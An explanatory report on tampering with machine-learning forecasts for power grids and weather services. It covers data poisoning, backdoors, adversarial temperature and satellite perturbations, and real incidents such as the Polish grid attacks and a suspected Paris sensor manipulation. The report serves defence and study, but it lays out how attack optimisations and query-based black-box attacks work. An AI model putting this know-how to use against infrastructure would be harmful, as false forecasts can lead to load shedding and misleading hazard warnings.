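# Security of machine-learning forecasts for critical infrastructure: poisoned training data, tampered data feeds and the checking of uploaded files

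## How infrastructure forecasts are built and who could tamper with them

Operators of electricity grids, weather services and other essential systems plan around forecasts. A growing number of them produce those forecasts with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past records instead of following rules written by an engineer. The program then makes each day's forecast from fresh readings, many of them from outside companies. Anyone who can alter the records or the readings can alter the forecast without breaking into the program. Energy researchers call this false data injection, and *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reports that it has attracted considerable research attention in recent years.

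A grid operator's day-ahead demand forecast, for example, estimates how much power its customers will draw in each hour of the next day. The operator needs this estimate because supply must match demand from moment to moment and many power stations take hours to start. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, produces 24 hourly figures for the following day at 2 pm every day (Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues, 2026, *LAF-Net*).

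### From the meter to the control room

The forecasting pipeline runs from data collection through storage, training and prediction to the decision that uses the forecast. It begins with meters, but no single meter measures the demand of a whole region. PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, calculates the demand of a utility's area by adding the net power that flows into the area, the power that stations inside it generate, and a share of transmission losses. One wrong reading from a large power station therefore changes the recorded demand of its area.

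Under its load-forecasting manual, PJM (2026) lets a utility accept the calculated figure or supply its own, either by typing it in or by uploading an XML file, a text file in which labels mark each value. The file must follow a schema, which specifies its field names, types, units, order and permitted values. Utilities can also correct data they have already sent. In April, for instance, they can freely edit the hourly values for January through April. PJM asks them to announce every change, because without a notice it can tell that something has changed but "cannot readily identify specific changes". PJM uses these records for operational analysis and for a planning forecast that looks 20 years ahead. The day-ahead model also trains on historical load, though not necessarily on the same copy.

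The records used for forecasting contain gaps and distortions even before anyone tampers with them. At the *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) held by NESO, Britain's grid operator, staff explained that small installations and equipment behind customers' meters send NESO no data, and that the registers of such installations vary widely in quality. NESO also trains its local forecasts on measured flows without correcting for its control room's interventions on the local networks.

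The second ingredient is weather, which usually arrives as a data feed, a stream of values that a system fetches automatically from a supplier through an API (a software interface). PJM (2023) reported that its short-term forecast used a weighted average of three vendors' weather forecasts, with weights that change according to each vendor's past performance. On hot days, one extra degree Fahrenheit goes with roughly 2,600 MW of extra demand, compared with about 400 MW per degree where demand responds least. If the three weights were equal, one vendor would have to be wrong by three degrees to move the average by one. Britain long relied on a single vendor for weather forecasts. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025) records that this kept costs down but created a "critical and single source of error", and NESO has since begun to take in additional sources.

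Readings and files then go into storage. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, keeps meter data, live grid measurements, submissions from market participants and vendor data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes much of the data that the operator's applications accumulate as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and hard to access. It adds that some data not previously considered sensitive may need stronger protection once a model uses it for critical decisions.

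### Training, prediction and the size of an error

Suppose a model predicted demand from temperature alone, with the formula *demand = a + b × temperature*. Training searches for the values of *a* and *b* that bring the formula's answers closest to the demand recorded on past days. These adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. To predict tomorrow's demand, the operator puts tomorrow's expected temperature into the finished formula, which is much quicker than training. On PJM's hottest days *b* would be about 2,600 MW per degree.

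The toy formula also shows how the two main kinds of tampering differ. Data poisoning alters the past records, so training produces a wrong *a* or *b*, which makes every later forecast worse even if tomorrow's temperature is right. Feed tampering alters the value the formula receives for tomorrow's temperature, so the parameters stay correct and the damage ends when true readings return.

Real models use more inputs and far more parameters. Many are neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of simple calculations. The network that Jiang and colleagues built for MISO has 90,778 parameters. They trained a separate copy for each of MISO's 38 local areas, and each copy took under 30 minutes to train. They used records from May 2024 to 1 March 2025 for training and the following four weeks for testing. Demand patterns change over time, so operators repeat the training. PJM lists routine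 retraining of its neural networks among its ways of reducing error. Retraining also allows recently altered records to affect the model.

The usual score for a forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each hour, take the gap between forecast and actual demand, ignore its sign, divide by the actual demand, and then average over all the hours:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

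| Hour | Actual demand | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 MW | 98,000 MW | 2.0% |
| 2 | 120,000 MW | 123,000 MW | 2.5% |
| 3 | 110,000 MW | 108,900 MW | 1.0% |

The MAPE here is (2.0 + 2.5 + 1.0) / 3, or about 1.8%. In the MISO test, the two commercial vendors' forecasts had MAPEs of 2.38% and 2.35% across the whole system, and the network that combined them had a MAPE of 1.47%.

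MAPE discards the sign of each error, so it can hide forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. At the daily peak hour, both MISO vendors had an unremarkable MAPE of about 2.4%, but their forecasts were on average about 1,700 MW too low, which accounts for nearly all of their average absolute error. An attacker could use this weakness to hide a small, steady bias. MISO's figures imply that demand averaged about 69,000 MW in the test month, so a constant 1% shift, or 690 MW, would be less than half of the better vendor's average absolute error. An operator who also tracked the average signed error would be more likely to notice the shift.

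### How far operators rely on these models

In the last step of the pipeline, the operator acts on the forecast. PJM uses its forecast to choose which power stations to start for the next day and to approve requests to take equipment out of service. A forecast that is too low can leave too few stations ready, and one that is too high makes the operator pay for stations it does not need. PJM's day-ahead market, however, runs on the demand that buyers bid for, not on this forecast.

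Electricity operators already use machine learning routinely in forecasting. PJM's hourly forecast looks seven days ahead using a suite of neural networks and pattern-matching programs, and PJM describes it as one of its first uses of machine learning. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, put deep neural networks (networks with many layers) into production for load forecasting in October 2023 after five years of research, Verdict reported. ERCOT has models that forecast the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers up to a week ahead. In Britain, NESO's *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025) shows a machine-learning model of national demand entering use in 2025, and NESO's solar forecasting now draws on a system it developed with Open Climate Fix.

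Weather services have gone through the same change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a machine-learned model called AIFS operationally since 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*). It put a second version into service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), alongside its established forecasting system, which calculates the weather from physical equations. NESO's newest wind and solar forecasts use one of ECMWF's physics-based products, so an error at a weather service can pass through several pipelines before anyone acts on it.

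People still review the model's forecast before acting on it. PJM's dispatchers change the forecast throughout their shifts, and PJM Inside Lines' *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* credits their experience with improving it. This gives some protection against crude false data, such as a heatwave in January, but much less against a shift of one or two per cent, which looks like ordinary forecast error.

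### Four places to tamper

An attacker can tamper with the live feed, the stored records, an uploaded file and its schema, or the trained model. Each requires different access, and people in ordinary jobs already have some of that access.

| Point of attack | Access the attacker needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Live feed | Control of a supplier's output, of the connection that delivers it, or of a sensor | Supplier's staff; criminals or a state group inside the supplier's systems |
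| Stored records | Permission to write or correct past data | Staff of the operator or of a utility; an intruder with their passwords |
| Uploaded file and schema | An account that may submit files, or control of the software that generates them | Utilities, market participants, large customers; a thief of their credentials |
| Trained model | Write access to the stored parameters, or control of the training run | Insiders; a software or cloud supplier; a state group with long-standing access |

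Of the four, the **live feed** is the furthest outside the operator's control. The attacker changes the data that the trained model reads. For a sensor, physical access may be enough, as the suspected tampering with weather equipment at a Paris airport suggests. The attack's success depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internal parameters. A black-box attacker does not, but can often learn a good deal by sending it queries and studying the outputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) points out that operators increasingly run load forecasting on cloud platforms, where an outsider may be able to do this without entering the operator's internal network. Researchers normally also set a perturbation limit, the largest change an attacker can make while hoping to go unnoticed.

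An attacker who alters the stored records must wait until the next training run for the change to have any effect. The permission needed may be routine. PJM's rules let every reporting utility revise up to four months of hourly demand, because meters fail and people make mistakes. A malicious edit would go through the same process as an honest correction.

An uploaded file can match the required schema and still contain false values. It can also change the meaning of true values, for example by switching a unit or the order of two columns, and this can happen as easily by accident as on purpose. Some of the companies that submit files have money at stake. Tampering can shift locational marginal prices, the prices that an electricity market sets at each point on the grid, so a trader or a large customer may have a financial motive unrelated to sabotage.

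**The trained model.** Someone who can replace the model's parameters can alter its forecasts without falsifying any readings. They could also install a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Poisoned training records can also produce a backdoor, so an attacker can create one without write access to the model. Write access is usually the hardest kind of access to get, and an intruder who has it may well have simpler ways to do harm.

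An attacker's motive also affects whether they push the forecast up or down. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) links inflated load records to economic loss, because the model then overestimates demand, and deflated records to blackouts. A state that wants disruption would therefore push the forecast down, while a company that profits when the operator buys too much power would push it up.

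### What attackers have done so far

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is the closest official record of falsified operational data. It is a joint advisory with six other US bodies, published on 7 April 2026 and expanded on 22 July. Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and similar machinery. The advisory reports that since at least March 2026 a group affiliated with Iran had disrupted controllers in local government, water and energy organisations, connecting over the internet with the manufacturers' own programming software. The intruders copied the files that hold a controller's instructions, altered or deleted parts of them, and manipulated the data on operators' displays. They also disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe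 state without warning staff. At one victim, the altered file kept the ordinary control logic and overrode only the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

Attackers do falsify what infrastructure operators see, but the agencies described changes to displays and control logic, not to the data behind a forecast.

A different kind of attack struck Polish energy companies on 29 December 2025. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, it hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a heat-and-power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The farms' remote-access devices accepted logins without a second factor, and much of the equipment behind them still had its default passwords. The attackers damaged the remote terminal units, which link each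 site to the grid operator, by loading corrupted firmware or deleting files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but generation continued and the Polish power system remained stable. At the heat-and-power plant, security software blocked a data-wiping program.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat-and-power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. The attackers entered through a private mobile network configured to let any device on it communicate with any other, and they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators restored service quickly and customers kept their heat. Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service (The Hacker News, 2026), while the security company Dragos pointed with medium confidence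 to ELECTRUM, which overlaps with the Russian group Sandworm (The Hacker News, *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid*, 2026).

CERT Polska called the December attacks purely destructive and compared them to arson. They left forecasting pipelines with missing data, which an operator notices at once, rather than false data. But an intruder who can replace the firmware of a remote terminal unit could in principle make it report false values instead of sending nothing.

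There is no publicly known case of an attacker poisoning the records behind an infrastructure forecast, or of a falsified forecast leading a grid operator to a wrong decision. The closest mention in the research literature is in the 2025 outlier-detection paper, which lists a 2018 event involving a load-forecasting service provider among those that drew attention to cyberattacks on power systems. This mention does not establish that anyone altered a forecast. The evidence that such attacks would work comes from experiments.

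The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because bad data can go unnoticed in these systems for a long time. When ERCOT studied anomalies in its market prices, it traced most of them to wrong input data in the program that decides how much each power station should produce. ERCOT attributed none of this to attackers, but its rule-based checks were slow and prone to error, and some of the problems could go undetected for more than six months.

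## Changing the weather data behind an electricity-demand forecast

People heat and cool buildings with electricity, so demand depends on the temperature as well as the time of day and the date. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* uses in its tests a standard forecasting benchmark that predicts demand from only temperature and calendar variables, such as the day of the week. A falsely low temperature raises the demand forecast in a cold month and lowers it in a hot month.

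An operator holds its own load records and trained model, and the calendar is public, but tomorrow's temperature usually comes from an outside weather service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) chose temperature as their target for this reason in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker might also corrupt the observations that an AI weather model starts from, as *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) demonstrates.

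### The attacker's problem

With the toy formula *demand = a + b × temperature*, the best attack is obvious. Someone who can change the temperature by at most 4 °F changes it by exactly 4 °F, and the forecast moves by four times *b*. A neural network takes in temperatures for many hours and often several cities, and raising one of them may push the forecast up while raising another pushes it down. The attacker has to find the best combination. Chen and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem, given here in slightly simplified notation:

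minimise γ × f(L, T̃, C) over T̃, subject to |T̃ᵢ − Tᵢ| ≤ ε for every temperature i

Here f is the trained model, L the past loads, C the calendar and other indicators, T the true temperatures, T̃ the altered ones, and ε the limit on the temperature change, in degrees. The attacker sets γ to 1 to push the forecast down and to −1 to push it up. The attack is almost the same calculation as training, except that it keeps the parameters fixed and changes the data to increase the error rather than reduce it.

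Chen and colleagues capped the size of each change, but the limit can take other forms. An attacker who fears a check on the average might cap the total change, and one who can reach only a few sensors might cap the number of altered values.

A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters to calculate the gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction each temperature moves the forecast. The attacker shifts every temperature a little in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the changes reach the limit. The result may be less harmful than the worst possible attack, because the network's response is too irregular to calculate that attack exactly.

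### Working without the parameters

In one black-box attack, the attacker trains a substitute model of the same general type on past load and weather data, finds temperatures that distort its forecasts, and feeds them to the real model. This works because models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same altered inputs, though researchers cannot fully explain why. Much of the data is easy to get. Chen and colleagues downloaded load data from the European grid operators' public platform and weather data from a commercial API.

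Alternatively, if the operator buys its forecasts from an online service that others can also use, the attacker can submit a set of inputs, change one temperature slightly, and compare the answers. The difference gives an estimate of one slope. Each slope takes two queries, so one city's 24 hourly temperatures take 48 queries for every round of adjustment. A provider could notice or limit that traffic, and newer methods try to use fewer queries. *TSFAdv* (2026) does this by concentrating on the periodic patterns in a series that forecasting models are most sensitive to.

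### The Swiss experiment

Chen and colleagues tested both routes on hourly Swiss demand from 1 January 2015 to 16 May 2017, with day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities. They trained on 80% of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. They built a feed-forward network, which takes in all the hours at once; a recurrent network, which works through them in order; and an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra controls that help it carry information over longer spans. They changed no temperature by more than 4 °F (2.2 °C).

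| Network | MAPE, unaltered temperatures | MAPE, attack through a substitute | MAPE, attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The query attack did more damage than the substitute-model attack on all three networks, because it measured the slopes of the real model. In a separate comparison on the recurrent network, it did about as much damage as a white-box attack, so keeping the parameters secret gives little protection if outsiders can query the model freely. An ordinary laptop produced each set of false temperatures in under a second.

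Weather forecasts can be off by a few degrees without any tampering. The errors in the first column already include the effect of such misses, because the unaltered inputs were themselves forecasts. Ordinary misses go in both directions and many cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses every change to make the demand forecast worse.

The networks also reacted strongly. Temperature changes limited to 1 °F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, or at least 5% of Swiss demand, which ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW. The 2,600 MW per degree that PJM reports for its hottest days is less than 2% of a summer peak of around 150,000 MW. The two systems differ in climate and size, but the gap suggests that the attack exploited quirks of the trained networks as well as the real link between weather and demand. If so, a model with a smoother response to temperature would be harder to attack,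 even if it were no more accurate on normal days.

### From a wrong forecast to a shortage

Unit commitment is the day-ahead choice of which power stations will run. The operator looks for the cheapest plan that meets the forecast demand and respects the stations' physical limits, including how long each must stay on or off and how fast it can change its output. It also keeps spare capacity in reserve in case demand exceeds the forecast or a station fails. During the day, the operator divides the actual demand among the running stations. If they cannot cover it, the last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid in balance.

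A forecast that is too high mainly costs money. Chen and colleagues altered temperature data to raise the forecast over three weeks of test data. Small changes added little beyond extra start-up costs. On some days, larger changes added the equivalent of four or five hours of normal operating costs, at about $72,000 an hour, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost.

A forecast that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, because the operator can turn down surplus stations but may not be able to start missing ones in time. Chen and colleagues simulated the effects of low forecasts on a power system with seven generators totalling 11,900 MW and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. Their program chose which generators to run using the false forecast, then tried to meet the real demand with them. When temperatures were altered by up to 4 °F to lower the forecast, the operator had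 to shed load on 19 of 70 days (27%) under the substitute attack and 22 (31%) under the query attack. On one day, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

Errors of that size caused a shortage on only some days because generators add capacity in large blocks. Suppose the false forecast is 7,000 MW and the real demand is 8,000 MW. With the 3% reserve, the operator schedules at least 7,210 MW of capacity. If the cheapest combination of stations that meets this target provides 7,500 MW, the grid is 500 MW short, but if it provides 8,200 MW, there is no shortage.

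The running generators also changed their output too slowly to follow demand on 90% of simulated days under the substitute attack and 86% under the query attack. These figures are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happened with correct temperatures.

### How far the result carries

The simulated system was much more fragile than a real one. It had only seven generators, so one wrong decision could remove an eighth of all capacity. Its 3% reserve came to about 240 MW at a demand of 8,000 MW, while real operators normally hold enough to cover the sudden loss of their largest station, which here would mean at least 1,500 MW. The simulated operator also could not correct its plan once the day began, because it had no fast-starting gas turbines, no imports and no new forecast. Dispatchers at an operator such as PJM would see demand running above the morning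 forecast hours before the evening peak, and would probably have avoided many of the simulated shortages by buying expensive power.

Chen and colleagues also made the substitute attack easier by training the substitute on exactly the same data as the real model and assuming that the attacker knew which type of network the operator used. They acknowledge that a smaller or different data set could weaken the attack. The attacker would also need access to the weather feed. PJM gives its three vendors equal weight, so an attacker inside one vendor would need to change that vendor's temperatures by 12 °F to move the average by 4 °F, and a discrepancy that large is easy to catch.

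The simulation also left out the transmission network, which understated the danger, because real power lines have limits and can overload. In a follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and colleagues repeated the test on two standard model grids. The smaller one has 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Total capacity was more than 1.5 times the yearly peak, and correct forecasts caused no load shedding. Over 122 test days, an attacker who knew the layout of the 14-bus grid and could alter temperatures by 5 °F caused shedding on more than 100 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the layout and chose buses at random did less damage, though still a good deal.

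This version rules out a general lack of power stations as the cause of the shortages, and the comparison with correct forecasts shows that the attack caused them. However, it still uses the 3% reserve and the fixed day-ahead schedule, and the test on the larger 118-bus grid covers only one day. The experiments show reliably that small temperature changes can produce large forecast errors. How often such errors would leave customers without power depends on the operator's reserves and its ability to adjust the schedule during the day, and neither study tested those factors.

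Staying unnoticed may be harder than the formula implies. Chen and colleagues judged stealth by the size of the change and the similarity of the temperature curves, and did not run a detector. Their attack also optimises the inputs of each forecast separately. A model that forecasts every hour reuses most of the same readings an hour later, so the false temperature for a given hour could differ between the two forecasts. An operator who kept both copies could compare them. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds the condition that each point in time must have the same false value in every forecast that uses it, and reports a method that remains effective under this condition in both white-box and black-box tests.

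Other recent attacks limit the number of changes. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked forecasts of household electricity use by altering recent meter data, with full knowledge of the model. They raised the error by up to 2.42 times while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. They counted the error only at those steps, so the effect on the whole forecast would be smaller. They describe the altered steps as those where the model is most confident, but their rule selects the steps with the widest prediction intervals, where the model is ordinarily least certain. Large errors are common at such steps anyway, which inflates the attack's score but would also make the attack easier to mistake for ordinary forecast error.

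### Restoring power after a blackout

An operator has much less margin for error when it is rebuilding a grid after an outage. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chen Chao, Zixiao Ma and Ziang Zhang simulated a local distribution network with 123 buses that a fault had split into four microgrids, each running on its own batteries, solar units or similar sources. The operator reconnects customers in up to four stages, following a plan based on load forecasts. The researchers trained two types of neural network on hourly load profiles of US commercial and residential buildings, using 72 hours of past data for each forecast. They attacked the forecasts for seven buses by altering the few weather values that mattered most, then checked whether the resulting plan would work under the real load.

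| Microgrid | Altered weather values needed | Result | Load left unrestored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none sufficed | Fully restored | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | Failed at stage 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Failed at stage 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | Failed at stage 2 | 81.0% |

A conventional attack that altered 72 values did no better in most cases. It left a little more load unrestored in microgrid 4 and about the same in microgrid 2, and it did not disrupt microgrid 3. An attacker therefore does not need to change many inputs, and a check that looks for widespread changes in a weather feed could miss an attack that changes only a few.

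The forecast errors behind these failures were small. At the second stage in microgrid 4, the plan was made for a load of 2,822 kW and the real load was 2,844 kW, a gap of less than 1%. The plan still failed because most local sources stay at their planned output. Only the few that set the microgrid's voltage and frequency can make up the difference, and from the second stage onward the simulation limits how fast their output can change. A 21 kW gap at the first stage, before that limit applied, did not cause a failure.

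A plan that fails on a 1% error would probably fail without an attacker, because demand after a blackout is unusually hard to predict. Heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners that have been off all start together. The simulation sets this initial surge at 24% to 133% above normal load, depending on the customers and the time of day, but assumes that the forecast is accurate apart from the tampering. The study gives stronger evidence that restoration plans need more margin than it does that an attacker could reliably exploit them. Chao, Ma and Zhang recommend letting the fixed-output sources carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the flexible ones have room to respond later. That margin would absorb ordinary forecast errors as well as false data.

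### Wind, solar and price forecasts

Wind and solar forecasts also depend on weather feeds. Conventional stations have to supply whatever demand remains after wind and solar, so a wind forecast that is 1,000 MW too high leaves the operator as short as a demand forecast that is 1,000 MW too low.

Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, attacked an LSTM that forecasts wind power from wind speed, wind direction, temperature and past output. They changed the inputs in repeated small steps and carried part of each step's direction into the next, which keeps the false series smooth. Their method produced larger errors from smaller changes than a single-step attack, whether the attacker had full knowledge of the model or worked through a substitute model. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack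 on Wind Power Forecasting*, argue that most earlier attacks on renewable forecasts ignored detection and might fail wherever an operator runs a detector. Their attack includes the detector's score in the optimisation, so the attacker can balance damage against the risk of discovery. A detector that does not stop an attack may therefore still force the attacker to weaken it.

Solar forecasts for the next few minutes often rely on photographs of the clouds. In *FEMUS-Nowcast*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) altered such images. At the strongest setting, this raised the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, by 5 to 16 times. An attacker would need access to the camera or its connection rather than to a weather API. Training the model on altered images as well as clean ones largely restored its accuracy.

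False data can also pass from one forecast to another. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Clemens Kortmann and Eike Cramer attacked a network that predicts German electricity prices from the day-ahead forecasts of load, wind and solar power. Factories use such price forecasts to move energy-intensive work into cheap hours. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network and compared two attacks on data for November 2024. One made the price forecast as wrong as possible, and the other tried to reverse the day's price pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap.

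The first attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large as the second did, but it did much less harm. It mostly shifted the whole day's prices up or down, and a factory that runs in the cheapest hours makes the same choice if every price is €20 higher. The second, upside-down attack changed which hours looked cheap. Kortmann and Cramer thought a person might overlook changes of up to about a tenth of each input's standard deviation. With changes of that size, factories still kept about 90% of the savings from flexible operation. At five times that size, the upside-down attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible plants.

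A grid operator, by contrast, is vulnerable to a uniform shift in the forecast, which leaves a factory's schedule intact but can make the operator start too few power stations. A 10% error at three in the morning also does far less harm than the same error at the evening peak. Two attacks with the same MAPE can therefore cause very different amounts of harm, and a test that reports only forecast error does not show the difference.

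## False readings from weather sensors and satellites

Every weather feed starts with readings from instruments such as thermometers, balloons, aircraft sensors and satellites. Someone who alters a reading passes a false value to everyone who uses the data. French police are investigating whether someone altered an airport thermometer's readings in April 2026, apparently for a bet.

### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

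Météo-France, the French weather service, runs an automatic station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport. The station's temperature reading jumped by about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April, and it jumped again on 15 April. On the second day, the reading had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling before it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Half-hourly readings in Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța* show it back at about 16 °C half an hour after the second peak. An analytics firm found no similar rise at any other station in the area, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

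Humidity at the station fell sharply at around the same time, as it would if someone had warmed the air around the instruments. Warmer air can hold more moisture, so relative humidity falls when air heats up without gaining moisture. If air at 60% relative humidity warms from 16.9 to 21.9 °C, its relative humidity drops to about 44%.

Each spike set that day's highest temperature, which people had bet on. Polymarket, an online market for bets on real-world events, used this one station to settle its Paris temperature bets. On 15 April, one account bet $119, about 20 times its usual amount, and made $21,398. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on 6 April, while Euronews (2026) reports almost €30,000.

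Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data, but it has not described those findings. Online theories that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter are unverified. The instruments would have been easy to reach. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) described a one-metre fence beside a public road, with no camera covering it. It also reported that police had made no arrest by late April.

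The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation in May. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* mentioned the investigation in August without specifying its scope, and still called the manipulation "presumed". The odd readings, the winning bets and the complaint are on record, but not the method, the culprit or any connection between the culprit and the bettors.

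Outsiders raised the alarm. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both spikes. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company that certifies insurance that pays out automatically when a reading crosses a threshold, had set up alerts for sudden temperature changes. Météo-France still recorded 22 °C for Paris on the evening of 6 April, and the second spike came nine days later. A test for impossible values would have missed both, since 22 °C is ordinary for Paris in April. The readings looked false because the temperature rose so quickly and did not rise nearby. A digital signature would not have helped if someone heated the sensor, because the station would have signed the false reading.

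Anyone who relied on that thermometer alone received a wrong temperature. Pilots use airport temperatures to work out take-off distance and climb rate, so the possible harm went well beyond the betting. Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but still relied on a single source. None of these reports describes an effect on a weather forecast, and a large effect is unlikely because weather services combine each station's readings with many others.

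### How many readings become one picture

Data assimilation is the step in which a weather service merges its readings into a single picture of the atmosphere. The picture is a grid of points around the globe, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at several heights. Instruments rarely sit exactly on a grid point, so the service starts from a first guess, which is a short forecast made from the previous picture. It then adjusts that guess towards the new observations. For a single temperature *x*, this means finding the value that makes the following sum as small as possible:

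(x − b)² / σ_b² + Σ (x − oᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here *b* is the first guess, each *oᵢ* is an observation, and each σ is the typical error of the corresponding source. Dividing by σ² gives more weight to the more reliable sources.

Suppose the first guess and four nearby stations all give 17 °C, a tampered station gives 22 °C, and all six are equally reliable. The sum of squared differences is smallest at their average, 17.8 °C, so a 5 °C error in one thermometer raises the estimate by 0.8 °C. In practice the effect would probably be smaller, because weather services compare each reading with the first guess and those from nearby stations, and can reject one that disagrees this much.

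Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that weather services merge, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, and a satellite in polar orbit scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours. Someone who controls a satellite's data could therefore change the readings for almost every place by an amount too small to notice, whereas someone standing beside a thermometer can change the reading for one place by a noticeable amount. False data can also affect results after the attack ends, because weather services use each merged picture of the weather as the first guess for the next one.

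### A false hurricane from a little noise

Erik Imgrund, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Konrad Rieck tested whether changes that small could harm the forecasts of GenCast, a weather model from Google. GenCast takes two successive pictures of the atmosphere, predicts the picture 12 hours later, and then uses that prediction to make the next one. Four rounds give a two-day forecast. In each round the model starts from random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the earlier pictures. Different starting noise gives a slightly different forecast, and the spread between forecasts indicates how uncertain the weather is.

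The attacker tries to make the forecast show a chosen event at a chosen place two days later, using only small changes to the two starting pictures. Finding those changes is an optimisation problem, as in the Swiss electricity experiment. Imgrund and colleagues required the changes to each variable to average zero across the grid, so that they added noise but no overall shift. They also capped the increase in noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the first guess's usual error.

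They based this cap on how much error one satellite could introduce. They reasoned that about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's system, so an average one accounts for more than 1% of the observation error, and 0.25% is a cautious limit. Their count comes from the documentation of ERA5, ECMWF's archive of past weather, so it probably includes satellites that have since retired. If there are fewer satellites, each has more influence and the cap is more cautious.

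To find the most harmful changes, the attacker must work out how each starting value affects the final forecast. For a two-day forecast, this means tracing effects back through 160 noise-removal steps, which takes too much computing power. Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 steps in each round of the forecast with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low level. They refined the changes over 50 repetitions, scaling them back under the cap each time. When they used a cruder single-step method instead, the attack lost between 28% and 66% of its effect, depending on the variable.

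The researchers picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas, and a random time in 2022 for each. An event counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal average by more than a threshold based on the 99th percentile of past yearly extremes.

| Forecast variable | Added noise needed for a false extreme | Average change at the 0.25% cap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
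| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s (111 km/h) | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

A 12-hour average wind of 111 km/h is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Imgrund and colleagues summarise the size of the attack as less than 0.1% of the measurements. They varied the amount of noise, spread thinly over the grid, so the figure does not mean that an attacker could falsify only one reading in a thousand.

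They also used the attack to hide three real events, starting two and a half days before each one peaked. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast removed the rain from the target region. The intermediate forecasts showed the storm weakening plausibly over the ocean before it reached land. For Hurricane Katrina, they lowered the forecast wind at New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast, which moved the predicted landfall there. The attack on the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing because it produced temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question in summer. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a believable temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

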